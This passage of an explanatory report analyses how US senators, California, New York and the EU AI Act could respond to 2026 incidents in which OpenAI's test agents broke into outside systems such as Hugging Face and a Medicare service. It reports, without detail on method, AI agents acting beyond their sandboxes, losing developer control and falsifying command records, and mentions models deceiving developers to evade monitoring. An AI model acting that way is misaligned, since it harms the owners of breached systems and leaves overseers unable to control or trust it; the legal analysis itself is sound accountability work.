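Congress can demand explanations from a company but can't fine it for a break-in. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked 16 questions and requested internal policies and records by 1 October. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after noticing rogue behaviour.

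Hawley's letter also complains that METR's investigators could not question the research model responsible for most of the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The objection is reasonable because transcripts show only what the agents did and wrote at the time. New experiments with the model, like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, could show whether clearer limits would have stopped it.

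A senator's letter is only a request, and the Senate would have to issue a subpoena to compel an answer. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubts that OpenAI will comply fully. Members of the House of Representatives had asked for its incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided only some of them, a week late. The inquiry could still help regulators. Written answers would give them more statements to compare with the company's records, and knowingly lying in such an inquiry is a crime.

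### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's safety policy legally binding. It applies mainly to large developers, with the same computation and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law that borrowed from it. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

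A company could break the Accord without violating SB 53, because the Accord is separate from the company's framework. But if the company copied the Accord's access clause into its framework, the law would require the company to keep it. The company could remove the clause later, but would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Legislators could get the same result by requiring every framework to cover unintended access, however little harm it causes.

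SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. An intrusion that injures nobody will rarely qualify, because the definition covers only four situations:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
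- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare break-in injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and both fell far short of a catastrophe, which California defines much as Illinois does. Only the rule on deception might still apply. The exception for tests probably wouldn't cover the command records that OpenAI's agents falsified in July, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. But as in Illinois, OpenAI could dispute whether the falsification showed a materially higher risk.

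If the Medicare case had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it under SB 53. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. Counting from that date, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to an office in California, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the owner of the affected system.

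New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The shorter deadline is an improvement, but it won't help the owner of a hacked statistics website if the incident isn't serious enough to report.

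A federal instruction may fill part of this gap. Infobae, citing Axios, reports that a working group that Ferguson co-chairs has ordered all AI companies to give immediate notice of security incidents. Companies that want good relations with the White House have a reason to follow its instruction, but a regulator would generally need a statute backing the instruction to fine a company for ignoring it.

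### California sues OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI uses older and broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November. It makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

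Both claims concern what OpenAI did before the Accord existed, but the first shows how a state could use a company's public promises against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The agents' use of the package server and the logs that nobody read are evidence that these assurances were misleading. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended the attack.

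Some of the complaint's other allegations need more support. It states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's technical report instead credits an alert on the company's own network, which suggests that OpenAI noticed late but without outside help.

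In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed break-ins, which supports his point, but OpenAI's statements about the problem could still be misleading even if the problem is common. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri also said that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may affect what a court orders OpenAI to do next, but not whether its earlier claims were true.

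The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that this risk outweighs the tests' social value. But the known attacks affected particular organisations, and tests of hacking ability help developers find dangerous models before release. A court could accept that OpenAI ran this test badly without ruling that such testing is a nuisance.

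The state wants an injunction, the return of any profits made through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty for misleading statements could be far larger if the court counted one violation for each person they reached. With 1,000,000 Californian customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, though courts have discretion over how to count violations and can set a lower amount.

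Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their models. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private claimants can't collect penalties under this law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with a practice, so the non-profits may qualify. They would still have to show which of the five companies' practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

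### Duties and fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to models regardless of what their developers have promised. It places the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these duties began on 2 August 2025 and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

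A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Arab48. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025, so it must show compliance in some other way.

The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so the Medicare break-in might not have counted. The code is particularly useful here because its five-day deadline also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It therefore covers more of the summer's incidents than SB 53 does, although "serious" is open to interpretation.

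The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Article 93 of the Act also allows the Commission to make commitments binding when a developer under scrutiny offers them to reduce a systemic risk. For example, a company could offer to block outside addresses by default in every training run. Once the Commission had made that commitment binding, it could fine the company for breaking it. The Commission must also take promises made in the code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

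### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Legal experts have questioned whether the EU AI Act covers the break-ins, because most happened in training or tests and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened in the Hugging Face case.

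This is a sensible aim for the law, but it is hard to find in the text. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system's intended purpose outside the laboratory. The exception does not seem to cover OpenAI's agents reaching a real company, because OpenAI was not trying them out on Hugging Face.

The Commission might have a stronger case over the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the attack. They made up only about 5% of the agents involved, but OpenAI sells that model. If it was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the Act did not yet apply to it. The research prototype behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so the exclusion fits it much better.

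Another difficulty is that the attack took place before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August, and OpenAI would probably contest a fine for anything it did in July. A fine would be easier to defend if it were for late or incomplete reports after 2 August, or for misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

### The Commission's questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright, which have little to do with unintended access to other systems. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the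 answers aren't enough, it can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the summer's break-ins and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later described the first requests as more general. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the two companies were sent specific questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

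Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. As with the Medicare break-in, a duty to report has no effect until the developer notices the intrusion. The Commission has the power to demand information, and could use it to find out how each company searches its logs and how far back.

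IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* noted in mid-October that the Commission was still gathering evidence and had announced no violation or penalty. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts with requests for information but could also open investigations.

### Who can act

| Who can act | Against what | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal prosecutors | Intentional access without authorisation (CFAA) | Fines; up to one year in prison for the basic offence, more for profit or deliberate damage |
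| The owner of the system | The same, with losses of at least $5,000 (CFAA) | Compensation and an injunction |
| FTC | Deceptive claims and unfair practices (Section 5) | An order, then more than $50,000 for each violation of it |
| US Senate | Any matter on which it could legislate | None for the break-in; it can compel evidence by subpoena |
| California's attorney general | Breaking a published framework, false statements about it and unreported critical incidents (SB 53) | Up to $1 million per violation |
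| California's attorney general | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation and an injunction |
| California's attorney general | Public nuisance | An order to end it |
| People and organisations that lost money or property | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in California | An injunction and the return of their money |
| New York's attorney general, from January 2027 | Violations of the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
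| European Commission | Failure to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents or answer questions properly (EU AI Act) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
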